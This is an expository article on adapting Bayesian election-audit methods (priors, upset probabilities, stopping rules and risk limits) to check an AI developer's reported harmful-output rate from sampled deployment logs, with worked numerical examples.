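# Bayesian sampling audits of an AI developer's reported harmful-output rate

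## What is claimed, what is logged and what is sampled

A Bayesian sampling audit of a harmful-output rate checks an AI developer's claim that the model its customers use produces harmful outputs no more often than a stated rate. An auditor draws outputs at random from the log, the stored record of what the model produced, and labels each one harmful or not harmful. The auditor then calculates the probability that labelling the whole log would contradict the claim. If that probability is very small, the auditor accepts the claim. Otherwise the auditor draws more outputs and calculates again.

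Statisticians and computer scientists designed the method to check a reported election winner against the paper ballots without recounting all of them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an audit of a deployed AI model's logs. Most of the evidence about the method's performance therefore comes from real or simulated votes, and applying that evidence to AI requires some justification.

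### What the rate counts

A harmful-output rate is a fraction, and a developer could truthfully report different rates for the same week depending on how it defines the numerator and denominator. Suppose a service has 1,000 users in a week, and each holds ten conversations with ten model outputs each. That makes 100,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. If the 50 fall in different conversations with different users, the rate is 0.05% of outputs, 0.5% of conversations and 5% of users. If they fill five conversations with one user, the rate is still 0.05% of outputs, but 0.05% of conversations and 0.1% of users.

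Real figures also vary with the unit counted. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent, while about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Both figures measure distress among users, not harmful replies, and their definitions differ slightly. The unit also determines how to sample, since a plain sample of outputs does not directly test a claim about users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that counts impressions, or single viewings of a piece of content. To estimate the share of users who saw at least one violation, the paper suggests sampling users first and then impressions within each user.

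The definition of harm can matter even more than the unit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. According to The Decoder, the most common severe form appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and milder forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moving the threshold from severe to mild therefore multiplies the rate by roughly twenty. The study covered only the consumer service Claude.ai, so its rates do not describe what businesses get from the same models. Rates can also change over time. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why.

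A failure rate on safety tests is a different quantity from a harmful-output rate. OpenAI's safety documentation for its GPT-Live voice models says that the tests concentrate on difficult cases and do not reflect rates in real use. An auditor could check a claim that, for example, at most 0.1% of all the replies the consumer app sent between 1 and 31 October met a particular written definition of harm.

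The claimed rate is the share of outputs that the developer reports as harmful. The threshold is the rate that the auditor tests against. It may be higher than the claimed rate, for instance when a contract allows 0.1% and the developer reports 0.04%. The verdict is the yes-or-no answer to whether the log's true rate is at or below the threshold. The auditor checks this verdict rather than the exact rate.

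### From ballots to outputs

Election officials audited by sampling long before the current methods existed. California has required a hand count in 1% of each county's precincts since 1965. Stark (2008), in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*, objected that no flat percentage short of 100% gives high confidence in every contest, because a close race needs a much larger sample than a landslide. He also pointed out that the statistical work of the time covered only how many precincts to check for a good chance of finding at least one error, assuming there were enough errors to change the winner. It didn't cover what to do after finding an error, although hand counts routinely turn up a few small ones. An auditor of AI logs would face the same problem almost at once, because finding three harmful outputs shows that the rate is above zero, and the developer never claimed it was zero.

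Stark's remedy was to start from the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong and require evidence against it. Officials count a random sample of ballots by hand, assess how surprising the result would be if the outcome were wrong, and then either confirm the outcome or count more, up to a full count if necessary. This procedure, called a risk-limiting audit, keeps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome below a limit fixed beforehand, whatever the true votes. The idea of testing evidence as it arrives is older, and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

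In *A Bayesian Method for Auditing Elections* (2012), Rivest and Shen used the ballots read so far to estimate the probability that reading all the rest would show the reported outcome to be wrong, which they called an upset. Their auditor stops once that probability is low enough. They described the approach as only slightly new, since others had already used similar methods on financial books. They did not show that it was risk-limiting, though they thought their experiments made that plausible. Malagon and Rivest state in *A Bayesian Approach to Election Audits* (2019) that Bayesian audits are not necessarily risk-limiting. So an upset probability of 5% does not by itself mean that the auditor would accept a false claim at most 5% of the time.

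*Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018), written partly in response to Colorado's audits of November 2017, gives the fullest account of the method. The method works with any voting rule, which is a great advantage in elections but matters little here, because comparing a rate with a threshold is a very simple rule. Rivest's extension to contests that span several counties looks more useful. Each county draws its own sample at its own pace, and the auditor adds up simulated totals from all of them. A developer whose log comes in separate parts for an app, a voice product and business customers could use the same arrangement.

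The parts correspond as follows.

| Election audit | Audit of an AI log |
|---|---|
| Paper ballot | One stored output |
| Manifest listing where every ballot is | Index of every output in the log |
| Reading a ballot by hand | Labelling an output |
| Rule that turns votes into a winner | Comparison of the harm rate with the threshold |
| Reported winner | Reported verdict |
| Full hand count | Labelling the whole log |
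| Upset: a full count gives another winner | Upset: full labelling reverses the verdict |

Rivest notes that an election audit is very fast in a landslide but can become a near-complete recount in a close race. Similarly, an audit of a harmful-output rate can require reviewing nearly every output when the true rate is just under the threshold.

Other parts of the comparison with elections fit badly. A county can count all its ballots by hand if necessary, and Stark and Rivest both rely on this by allowing only a full count to overturn a reported winner. No auditor will read every reply from a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users, so an audit of a doubtful claim will probably end when its budget runs out. Rivest allows for this in elections by letting the auditor publish the probability calculated from the sample so far. The paper ballot also has no good counterpart, because voters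 can check their ballots before casting them, whereas chatbot users do not check what the developer's system has stored about them.

Recent work on AI has used several of these elements separately. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that let an auditor stop at any time while still controlling the error rate. But its auditor picks test cases to provoke failures, so the audit does not estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

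### Drawing and labelling

In a simple random sample, every output in the log has the same chance of selection. For ballots, Rivest recommends rolling about twenty ten-sided dice in public and feeding the result into a standard cryptographic function, which generates as many random numbers as the audit needs. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm the selection. Officials must publish the results before anyone rolls the dice, because a cheat who knew which ballots the auditor would read could alter only the others. In an AI audit, the developer therefore has to fix the contents of the log before the roll.

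An auditor can also examine suspicious outputs, such as those a safety filter has flagged, as long as they are left out of the calculation. Flagged outputs show how often the filter's flags are correct, but mixing them into the random sample would bias the estimate of the harmful-output rate in the log.

A label is a decision by a person or another model about whether an output is harmful. Election auditors define the full hand count as the truth, although Stark and Rivest both acknowledge that people miscount. By the same convention, a log's "true rate" is the share of its outputs that the auditor's labellers would label harmful if they reviewed all of them. Rivest advises that people reading a ballot should not know how the machine read it, because they would be tempted to agree. Labellers who can see the developer's own labels face the same temptation.

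### Learning from a sample

A Bayesian auditor uses probabilities to describe their uncertainty about the log. The prior is the probability distribution over the possible harm rates before the auditor sees any outputs, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Rivest explains the update from prior to posterior with three tin cans, each either empty or holding a nut. You know that the cans are not all full and not all empty, which leaves six arrangements, and you consider them equally likely. The chance that most cans hold a nut is one half. You then shake the first can and hear a nut. Three arrangements remain, and two of them have nuts in most of the cans, so the chance is now two thirds.

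Harm rates work similarly, but there are more possible values. A common kind of prior is equivalent to a set of imaginary outputs, some harmful and some harmless, to which the auditor adds the real ones. If one auditor starts with 1 of each, labels 200 outputs and finds 1 harmful, she ends up with 2 harmful and 200 harmless, for an average estimate of about 1%. A second auditor trusts the developer more and starts with 1 harmful and 99 harmless. The same sample brings him to 2 harmful and 298 harmless, for an average of about 0.7%.

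Even a gap this small can lead the two auditors to different verdicts. Suppose the threshold is 2% and the log is very large. Direct calculation from these invented figures gives the first auditor a probability of about 8.8% that the true rate is over the threshold, and the second about 1.7%. If both require less than 5% to accept the claim, the second accepts it and the first goes on sampling, although both have read the same 200 outputs.

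The audit is sequential because the auditor can continue sampling. A simpler design fixes the sample size in advance, as *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) does in its Bayesian treatment of spot checks on AI-written documents. In one of its examples, a checker picks 5 claims at random from a document with 40 claims, 2 of them false. The document passes if the checker misses both errors, which has a 76% chance of happening. With a fixed sample, the checker stops after such a pass, however weak the evidence is.

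A sequential auditor works in batches. After each batch in Rivest and Shen's scheme, the auditor can declare the reported outcome correct, declare it incorrect, or decide that it is too early to tell and draw another batch. The auditor can declare the outcome incorrect only after a full count, so stopping early can lead to only one kind of mistake, accepting a false outcome, which Rivest and Shen call miscertification. For a log with a given true rate above the threshold, the miscertification risk is the chance that the audit ends in acceptance.

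### From an accepted claim to a safe model

Suppose the auditor accepts. Anyone who then concludes that the model rarely does harm, and that this will continue, has made four inferences: from the sample to the labelled log, from the labels to actual harm, from the log to everything the model produced, and from the logged period to the future. The upset probability covers only the first. This inference is statistical, and it can fail if the prior is too generous or if harmful outputs are so rare that a sample of reasonable size contains none.

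Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do. The threshold for "severe" can also be hard to apply. Anthropic's summary of the study reserves the term for cases where the AI's role has "fundamentally compromised" a person's autonomous judgment, and a labeller has to decide from the text alone whether that happened. Specialists disagree even on easier questions. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies on mental health were desirable, their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%. A larger sample doesn't solve these problems, because it only brings the auditor's estimate closer to the rate the same labellers would find if they labelled the whole log.

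The log may also be incomplete. Rivest warns election auditors not to draw their sample from the scanner's own list of ballots, because a malicious scanner could omit some, and a developer's log is more like that list than like the paper ballots themselves. Omissions can also be innocent. For example, OpenAI checks for deletions and opt-outs before it uses real conversations in its voice tests. Outsiders may not see a log at all. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that when the nonprofit Transluce studied how chatbots respond to users in crisis, the developers scanned a week of chats and shared anonymised patterns but no conversations.

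A log contains only indirect evidence about future rates of harmful output. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic from week to week and found that they often changed more during the life of a single model than when OpenAI replaced it with the next. A claim about October may therefore be a poor guide to December even if the developer does not change the model. The comparison also suggests that the most recent traffic gives the best forecast, which is a reason to prefer a recent log to a long one.

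## How the audit reaches its verdict

After each batch of labels, the auditor turns a count, such as 4 harmful outputs in 10,000, into an upset probability. In Rivest's method, a computer simulates many possible versions of the unexamined items, adds each version to the real sample, and records how often the total contradicts the reported outcome. This takes only seconds because it requires no new labels.

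### The stopping rule

Rivest illustrates the rule with a small contest between candidates A and B. Voters cast 254 ballots, and officials reported that B won. The auditor has drawn 54 ballots at random and found 23 for A and 31 for B, which leaves 200 unread. Each run of the simulation has five steps.

1. The computer perturbs each count in the sample, replacing it with a random number centred on that count. In the first run of the example, 23 becomes 26.0 and 31 becomes 25.2.
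2. It turns the perturbed counts into probabilities, here 50.8% for A and 49.2% for B.
3. It simulates the 200 unread ballots, giving each a 50.8% chance of being for A. In this run A gets 95 of them and B gets 105.
4. It adds the real sample, without the perturbation. The totals are 118 for A and 136 for B.
5. It applies the outcome rule. B has more votes, so this run agrees with the official result.

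In the second run, the perturbed counts are 30.7 and 26.1, and A finishes ahead by 135 to 119, which is an upset. A wins 114,783 of a million runs, so the upset probability is 11.48%. This exceeds the 5% limit, so the auditor must draw more ballots. If A had won fewer than 50,000 runs, the auditor would have accepted the result and stopped.

The random numbers in step 1 come from a gamma distribution, which gives only positive values. Its variance equals the original count, so its standard deviation is the square root of the count, or about 5.6 for a count of 31. This step supplies most of the uncertainty. Suppose the auditor skipped it and gave every unread ballot a 23 in 54 chance of being for A. By direct calculation, A would then win well under 1% of the runs, and the audit would stop at 54 ballots. Stopping there would be far too confident, because 54 ballots give only a rough idea of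 how the other 200 divide.

A million runs estimate the upset probability to within about 0.1 percentage points, and Rivest thinks a thousand may often be enough. With a thousand runs, an estimate near 5% would typically be off by about 0.7 points, which matters only when the result is close to the limit. Anyone with the auditor's labels and the random generator's starting number can repeat the calculation.

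### Pólya's urn and the bootstrap

Rivest and Shen also described a way to run the simulation with coloured balls, known as Pólya's urn. The auditor puts one ball for each candidate into an urn to represent the prior, and then one ball for every ballot in the sample. The auditor draws a ball at random and returns it together with a new ball of the same colour. Each new ball stands for one unread ballot, and the auditor keeps drawing until every unread ballot has a ball. The auditor then removes the balls that represented the prior and counts the rest.

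Rivest and Shen's slides *Bayesian Post-Election Audits* (2012) work through an election with five ballots, of which the auditor has read two, both for A. The urn starts with one prior ball for each candidate, so after these two ballots it holds three A balls and one B ball. B can win only if all three unread ballots are for B. The chance that the first is for B is 1/4. If it is, the urn then holds two B balls out of five, so the chance that the second is also for B is 2/5. If that one is too, the chance for the third is 3/6. Multiplying these gives an upset probability of 1/20, or 5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the auditor starts by treating all six possible tallies, from 5–0 to 0–5, as equally likely.

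The urn works because the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many balls of each colour are in the sequence, not on their order. So the auditor can treat the ballots in the sample as the first draws and draw the rest from the urn. This method produces whole ballots, while the gamma version in the 2012 paper can produce fractions of one. But the urn needs one draw for every unread item, which means nearly a billion draws per run for a log of a billion outputs. The gamma method needs only one random number for each kind of output.

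The same two ballots are weaker evidence in a larger election. In another example from Rivest and Shen's slides, two ballots for A give A only an 87.5% chance of winning, because many more ballots are unread. The chance falls back to 50% after two ballots for B, then reaches 96.7% after six more for A, and the audit stops. The effect of size soon levels off. In the 254-vote example, the upset probability, calculated directly, is about 14% if there are millions of unread ballots instead of 200. A log's size therefore has very little influence once the log is much larger than the sample.

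The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, replaces the gamma perturbation with resampling. The computer draws 54 ballots from the 54 in the sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some ballots count more than once and others not at all. It then scales up the result to represent the unread ballots. Rivest also describes a "double or nothing" version, in which a coin flip either doubles or deletes each ballot. He regards both as good approximations that are easy to explain. That holds when each candidate has dozens of votes in the sample, but an auditor's sample may contain only four or five harmful outputs.

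### From votes to a harm rate

For an AI log, the outcome rule compares the harm rate with the threshold. A rate equal to the threshold passes, which settles ties in advance, as Rivest requires. Because there are only two kinds of output, the auditor does not need to simulate anything. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) notes that the urn is one way to compute a Bayesian audit, not the only one.

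Call the log's true rate θ and the threshold T. Suppose the auditor starts with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely and amounts to one imaginary harmful output and one imaginary harmless one. If k of the n outputs in the sample are harmful, and the log is much larger than the sample, the posterior is a beta distribution, Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The upset probability is the part of that distribution above the threshold:

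P(θ > T) = P(X ≤ k), where X ~ Binomial(n + 1, T).

The right-hand side is the chance of finding k or fewer harmful outputs in n + 1 draws when the true rate is exactly T. A small upset probability therefore means the sample contains surprisingly few harmful outputs for a log whose true rate is T.

With a threshold of 0.1% and a sample of 10,000, a log exactly at the threshold would give 10 harmful outputs on average. If the auditor finds 4, the upset probability is about 2.9%, and the auditor accepts the claim. If the auditor finds 5, the upset probability is about 6.7%, and the audit continues.

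An auditor who has found 5 harmful outputs could accept after labelling roughly 510 more outputs, for a total of about 10,510, if none of the additional outputs is harmful. One more harmful output would raise the total needed to about 11,840. To estimate how much work remains, Rivest suggests simulating the next batch from the current posterior and checking how often it would end the audit. With a next batch of 5,000 outputs, the auditor could accept if no more than 3 were harmful. The chance of that, calculated directly rather than simulated, is about 65%.

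The prior matters a lot when the sample contains so few harmful outputs. In the basic version of his rule, Rivest uses no imaginary ballots, which is called the Haldane prior. For ordinary elections, he also recommends the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an imaginary ballot of each kind. The table gives the upset probabilities that these priors and the bootstrap produce for a threshold of 0.1%. All figures are direct calculations for a log much larger than the sample.

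| Harmful outputs in 10,000 | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Haldane prior | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 13.0% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

With a limit of 5%, the uniform prior leads to acceptance at 4 harmful outputs, the Jeffreys and Haldane priors at 5, and the bootstrap at 6. "Double or nothing" is even less suitable because it can turn 4 harmful outputs into at most 8, which would never put the rate above the threshold, so the upset probability would be zero. The Haldane prior has the same defect when the sample contains no harmful outputs. Rivest recommends that prior only if the first sample is large enough to include some votes for every candidate who might reasonably win. He suggests starting with about 20 ballots for a yes-or-no election question, but at a harm rate of 0.04%, an auditor would need 12,500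 outputs to expect 5 harmful ones.

A neutral prior also means something different here. Rivest insists on equal numbers of imaginary ballots for every candidate who could win, because unequal numbers would resemble stuffing the ballot box. In a two-candidate race, both candidates then start out equally likely to win. In an audit of a harm rate, one imaginary output of each kind gives a 99.9% prior probability that the rate is above 0.1%, so the auditor starts out almost certain that the claim is false. An auditor who wanted even odds on the verdict could start with 1 imaginary harmful output and about 693 harmless ones. With 5 harmful outputs in 10,000, this prior gives an upset probability of about 4.5%, and the claim passes.

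Starting the developer's claim at even odds amounts to adding several hundred harmless outputs to the sample, though it may sound fairer to the developer. Rivest and Shen feared that priors assuming a voting machine mostly works would mislead auditors precisely when the machine was misbehaving, so they preferred a prior that might require extra ballots. The same argument favours the uniform prior here, and in this example the auditor who finds 5 harmful outputs has to label only about 5% more outputs. The auditor has to choose the prior before drawing the sample, because anyone who has already found 5 harmful outputs knows which priors would lead to accepting the claim.

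*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published method in AI evaluation, which uses the same beta distributions for a different purpose. The method runs models repeatedly on a fixed set of test prompts and calculates, for each prompt, the probability that the chance of some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, is above a threshold. It then chooses whichever prompt would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. On two tests of AI agents, this needed 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly across prompts. It offered little advantage on a set of harmful requests where the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt. An auditor who chose outputs from a log this way could not treat them as a random sample, and the method would help little anyway if almost every output in the log were harmless.

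### Why the verdict needs a threshold and a margin

The stopping rule cannot confirm a developer's exact figure, such as 0.04%. In a log of a billion outputs, a rate of exactly 0.04% means 400,000 harmful outputs, and practically every simulated log would contain a different number. The upset probability would therefore stay near 100% until almost every output had been labelled. Rounding doesn't help much. Even if the auditor finds 4 harmful outputs in 10,000, matching the reported rate, the posterior gives only about a 19% chance that the true rate rounds to 0.04%.

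The auditor can still publish an estimate next to the verdict. In this example, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below about 0.092%. An auditor could also stop when an estimate becomes precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) proposes this for tests of language models. Sampling ends when the range containing the true score with 97% probability is narrower than a set width, by default 5 percentage points. For scores below 1%, the range must be narrower than one-fifth of that width, or 1 point by default. In nine trials, the method avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned test runs, although no score was low enough to trigger the stricter limit. One point is ten times the threshold in this example, so an auditor would need a much smaller width. Even a narrow range can include values on both sides of the threshold, which would leave the verdict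 open.

The number of outputs an auditor must label depends mostly on the margin, the distance between the true rate and the threshold. The next table shows approximately how many labels it takes to accept a claim at a threshold of 0.1%, assuming the uniform prior, a 5% limit, and harmful outputs turning up at exactly the true rate. These figures are again direct calculations.

| True rate | Outputs labelled before acceptance |
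|---|---|
| 0.02% | 5,000 |
| 0.05% | 12,000 |
| 0.08% | 70,000 |
| 0.09% | 275,000 |
| 0.099% | 27 million |

When the harmful-output rate is near the threshold, halving the margin between them roughly quadruples the number of outputs the audit must sample. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) gives the same relationship for election audits that only read ballots, where the sample size is proportional to one over the margin squared.

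If the threshold equals the true rate, the claim is true but has no margin. A log with one more harmful output would make it false, and no sample can tell the two logs apart. The upset probability then fluctuates as the sample grows, and may fall below 5% only by chance. A developer that measures its rate at 0.04% and asks for an audit at 0.04% is therefore asking for nearly a full count. With a threshold of 0.1%, a sample can settle the question, but acceptance supports only the weaker claim that the rate is at most 0.1%.

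Once the parties have fixed the threshold, the claimed rate plays no part in this calculation, so the developer neither gains nor loses by understating it. Some election methods do use the reported result, such as BRAVO, a risk-limiting method that tests whether the ballots look more like the reported vote shares or a tie. Rivest's *ClipAudit* (2017) points out that if the true shares are closer to a tie than to the reported shares, BRAVO will typically end in a full recount even when the reported candidate really won. A similar test of a harm rate would penalise a developer that claimed 0.02% when the truth was 0.07%, even though both are below 0.1%.

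### Using the developer's own labels

So far the auditor has ignored the developer's labels for individual outputs. In elections, auditors who can match each paper ballot with the scanner's record of it usually save a lot of work by comparing the two, which is called a comparison audit. Rivest groups the ballots by the vote the scanner recorded, then combines the groups in the same way as the counties in a multi-county contest. The urn version has one urn for each recorded vote.

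A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots because a working scanner makes few mistakes. It estimates the scanner's error rate, which should be close to zero, while an ordinary audit of a close race estimates vote shares near one half, where samples vary most. According to Fuller and colleagues, this makes the sample size proportional to one over the margin instead of one over the margin squared. For Connecticut, with a margin of 1% and a risk limit of 5%, they estimate that a comparison audit would need around 1,200 ballots. A formula for BRAVO in *ClipAudit* implies that an audit without comparison would need about 60,000, fifty times as many.

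Matching is easy for AI logs, since a developer can store its label next to the output. It is harder for paper ballots, because many scanners deliberately mix up their order to protect voters' privacy. But the statistical advantage mostly disappears.

Suppose a developer has labelled every output in a log of a billion and marked 400,000 of them harmful, or 0.04%. The auditor can count all 400,000 as harmful without reading them, since mistakes there could only lower the rate. A threshold of 0.1% allows a million harmful outputs, so the claim is false only if the developer missed more than 600,000, or about 0.06% of the outputs it labelled harmless. The auditor checks a random sample of those outputs for missed harms. If the developer missed none, the auditor could accept the claim after labelling about 5,000 outputs. An auditor who ignored the developer's labels would need to label about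 9,200 if 4 of them were harmful. Using the developer's labels therefore saves a little under half the work, compared with 98% in the Connecticut example.

The difference arises because a harm rate is already close to zero, which leaves much less variation for the comparison to remove. The remaining variation comes from harms the developer missed. In a tighter case, where the true rate is 0.09%, the ordinary audit needs about 275,000 labels. The comparison audit needs about 30,000 if the developer's labels catch every harmful output, about 150,000 if they catch half, and as many as the ordinary audit if they catch hardly any. The comparison audit is efficient when the developer's labels are nearly complete, but an auditor looking for missed harms cannot assume that they are.

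An auditor can recover some of the lost efficiency by using a classifier. Many classifiers score each output for how likely it is to be harmful, and the auditor can sample more heavily where the scores are high. Suppose 0.04% of all outputs are harmful, and the top 1% by score contain 80% of the harmful ones. An auditor who spends about one label in six on that top 1%, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, can estimate the rate as precisely as with a plain sample about 3.5 times larger. The remaining harmful outputs limit the gain because they are scattered thinly among the other 99%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning in this way to choose which content to label.

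The weights are correct only if the auditor knows how likely each output was to enter the sample. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes how this can go wrong on a video platform. Reviewers may start with the highest-scoring videos, to remove bad content quickly, and never reach some low-scoring ones. Grouping videos by score can correct the estimate if the reviewed videos resemble unreviewed videos with the same score. For an audit, it's simpler to insist on a label for every output in the sample.

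### When nobody can label the whole log

When a sample leaves the verdict unclear, the auditor of a large AI service cannot fall back on a full count as a county can. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes random checks on whether a provider runs its model honestly, notes that such a service may process billions of requests per day. At 30 seconds per output, a person would need 8.3 million hours to label a billion outputs, or more than 4,000 years of full-time work. A model could label them all, but the result would be a full count only if the auditor had agreed to treat that model's labels as the truth. Sampling is still possible because the sample size needed depends on the rates involved and hardly at all on the total number of outputs.

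The audit therefore needs a third possible result besides finding the claim true or false, which is "not certified". The auditor reports it when the budget runs out before the upset probability falls below the limit. The auditor accepts no claim in that case, so running out of money cannot lead to accepting a false one. However, developers whose true rates are only slightly below the threshold will often not be certified. Suppose the budget covers 20,000 outputs and the auditor checks the upset probability once, at the end. With a threshold of 0.1%, the auditor can accept the claim if at most 12 outputs are harmful. A developer with a true rate of 0.05% would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.08% only about 19% of the time.

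"Not certified" covers very different findings. If 16 of the 20,000 outputs are harmful, the upset probability is about 22%, and the claim is probably true. If 40 are harmful, the upset probability is over 99.99%, and the claim is almost certainly false. The auditor should therefore publish the upset probability with the result, as Rivest recommends for election audits that end early. Otherwise, readers may not know whether the auditor had too little evidence to certify the claim or had evidence that it was false.

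An AI auditor, unlike an election auditor, might reasonably reject a claim on the basis of a sample. Rivest and Shen say that an election audit should continue after detecting an upset "more for political reasons than for statistical reasons". A reported winner who loses because of a sample would probably demand a full count. A developer could object too, but nobody can offer it a full count, and if the rules forbade rejection, an auditor who had found 40 harmful outputs could not call the claim false. The auditor could announce beforehand that it will reject the claim if the upset probability exceeds, say, 99%. It might then reject a true claim, a mistake that election auditors avoid by counting every ballot.

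## Mathematical results on how often a false claim is certified

How often a Bayesian audit accepts a false claim depends on the log's true rate, which the auditor doesn't know. Theorems about election audits show that a 5% limit on the upset probability (the posterior probability that the claim is false) limits only the average chance of error over many possible rates. For a log just over the threshold, the chance of error can be several times higher, although a different prior and limit can keep it below 5% there too.

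### Average risk and worst-case risk

The upset probability, which depends on the sample, can differ greatly from the miscertification risk, which depends on the true rate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and an auditor with a uniform prior labels 10,000 outputs and checks the upset probability only once, accepting if at most 4 are harmful. By direct calculation, a log with a true rate just over 0.1% passes 2.9% of the time, a log at 0.15% passes 0.09% of the time, and a log at 0.2% passes about once in 60,000 audits. The average risk over all rates above the threshold, weighted by the prior, is only about 4 in a million, because the uniform prior gives nearly all its weight to rates such as 20% or 70%, at which a sample would almost never contain so few harmful outputs.

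Vora, in *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections*, describes the upset probability as a weighted average of risks. Morin, McClearn and colleagues, in *A Note on Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two-Candidate Elections*, warn that such an average can be considerably smaller than the worst case. The connection takes only a few lines to derive. Call the limit on the upset probability u. For any sample that leads to acceptance, the odds that the claim is false are less than u to 1 − u. Adding up over all such samples gives

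average risk < u/(1 − u) × P(claim true)/P(claim false) × P(accept | claim true),

where P(claim true) and P(claim false) come from the prior. If the prior gives even odds and u is 5%, the average risk is below 5.26%.

This bound holds however often the auditor checks, but it doesn't limit the risk at any particular true harmful-output rate. It also depends heavily on the prior. An auditor who starts with 1 imaginary harmful output and 3,000 imaginary harmless ones has an upset probability just under 5% before labelling anything, and so would follow the stopping rule yet accept every claim immediately, whatever the log contained.

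### A prior that limits the worst case

Vora proved that a Bayesian audit of a two-candidate election amounts to comparing the reported winner's votes in the sample with a threshold calculated in advance. In an election with 100,000 ballots, the Jeffreys prior and a 5% limit on the upset probability, the auditor accepts if the reported winner has at least 112 votes in a sample of 200, 217 in a sample of 400, or 25,731 in a sample of 51,200. The threshold exists because each extra vote for the reported winner makes a correct result more probable relative to an incorrect one. In an audit of a harm rate, each extra harmful output raises the upset probability, so every sample size has a largest acceptable number of harmful outputs. The auditor can publish these limits before drawing the sample.

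Vora also found a kind of prior that makes the audit risk-limiting. It gives half its weight to results in which the reported winner won, divided among them in any way, and the other half to the narrowest possible defeat. For an AI log, half the weight would go to rates at or below the threshold and half to a log with one more harmful output than the threshold allows.

With this prior, the average risk equals the worst-case risk. The prior contains only one rate at which the claim is false, so the average risk over such rates is the risk at that rate. No other rate at which the claim is false has a higher risk, because the auditor accepts only samples whose share of harmful outputs is below the threshold, and such samples become less likely as the true rate rises. According to Morin and colleagues, no audit with the same limits on both kinds of error needs fewer ballots on average, if the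 true tally comes from this prior.

Vora's theorem puts the risk limit at u, the limit on the upset probability. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, showed that for their form of the audit it is slightly higher, at u/(1 − u). They attribute the difference to when the auditor stops sampling. Vora's auditor turns to a full hand count as soon as the upset probability exceeds 1 − u, and so has fewer chances to accept a wrong result. The auditor in Huang and colleagues' version keeps sampling until acceptance or a maximum sample size. Even for Vora's version, the proof in the appendix establishes the limit of u only approximately. It strictly proves only that the chance of accepting a wrong result and the chance of an unnecessary hand count add up to less than 2u.

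In Huang and colleagues' version, an AI auditor stops only on acceptance or when the budget runs out. To keep the risk below 5%, the auditor needs an upset limit of 1/21, or about 4.76%. This correction is tiny compared with the effect of the prior.

Huang and colleagues also proved that an auditor can keep any prior and still limit the risk by lowering the upset limit far enough. The risk is highest for a tie, so the auditor only needs to calculate the risk in that case and lower the upset limit until the risk is acceptable. The reduction can be large. For an election with 20,000 ballots, a maximum sample of 2,000, a uniform prior and a check after every ballot, they calculated that a 5% risk requires an upset limit of 0.2%.

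### Checking after every output

The gap grows when the auditor checks more often. With the same threshold of 0.1%, uniform prior and 5% upset limit, but a check after every output, the auditor accepts after about 3,000 outputs if none is harmful, after about 4,740 if one is, and so on. The table shows how much each of these opportunities adds to the chance of accepting a log whose true rate is just over the threshold. The figures are direct calculations using the Poisson approximation, which is very accurate for rates this low.

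| Harmful outputs found | Outputs labelled at acceptance | Added chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 4,740 | 2.6 points |
| 2 | 6,300 | 1.8 points |
| 3 | 7,750 | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 9,150 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 10,510 | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 11,840 | 0.8 points |

An auditor who planned to check only once, at any one of these sample sizes, would have a 5% risk of certifying a false claim. Checking at every size raises the risk, because a log that fails one check can pass a later one. To pass for the first time at 4,740, for example, the log must have exactly one harmful output among the first 3,000, which has a probability of 15.0%, and none among the next 1,740, which has a probability of 17.4%. The probability of both is 2.6%. The total risk is about 11% over the first four checks and about 14% over all seven.

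With a budget of 20,000 outputs, the risk of certifying a log just over the threshold is about 17% if the auditor checks after every output, 9% if after every 5,000, and 4% if only once at the end. An auditor who wants four checks can lower the upset limit to 2.5%, which brings the risk back to about 4%. This calculation assumes exactly four checks, so the auditor has to redo it if the client later pays for another 20,000 labels.

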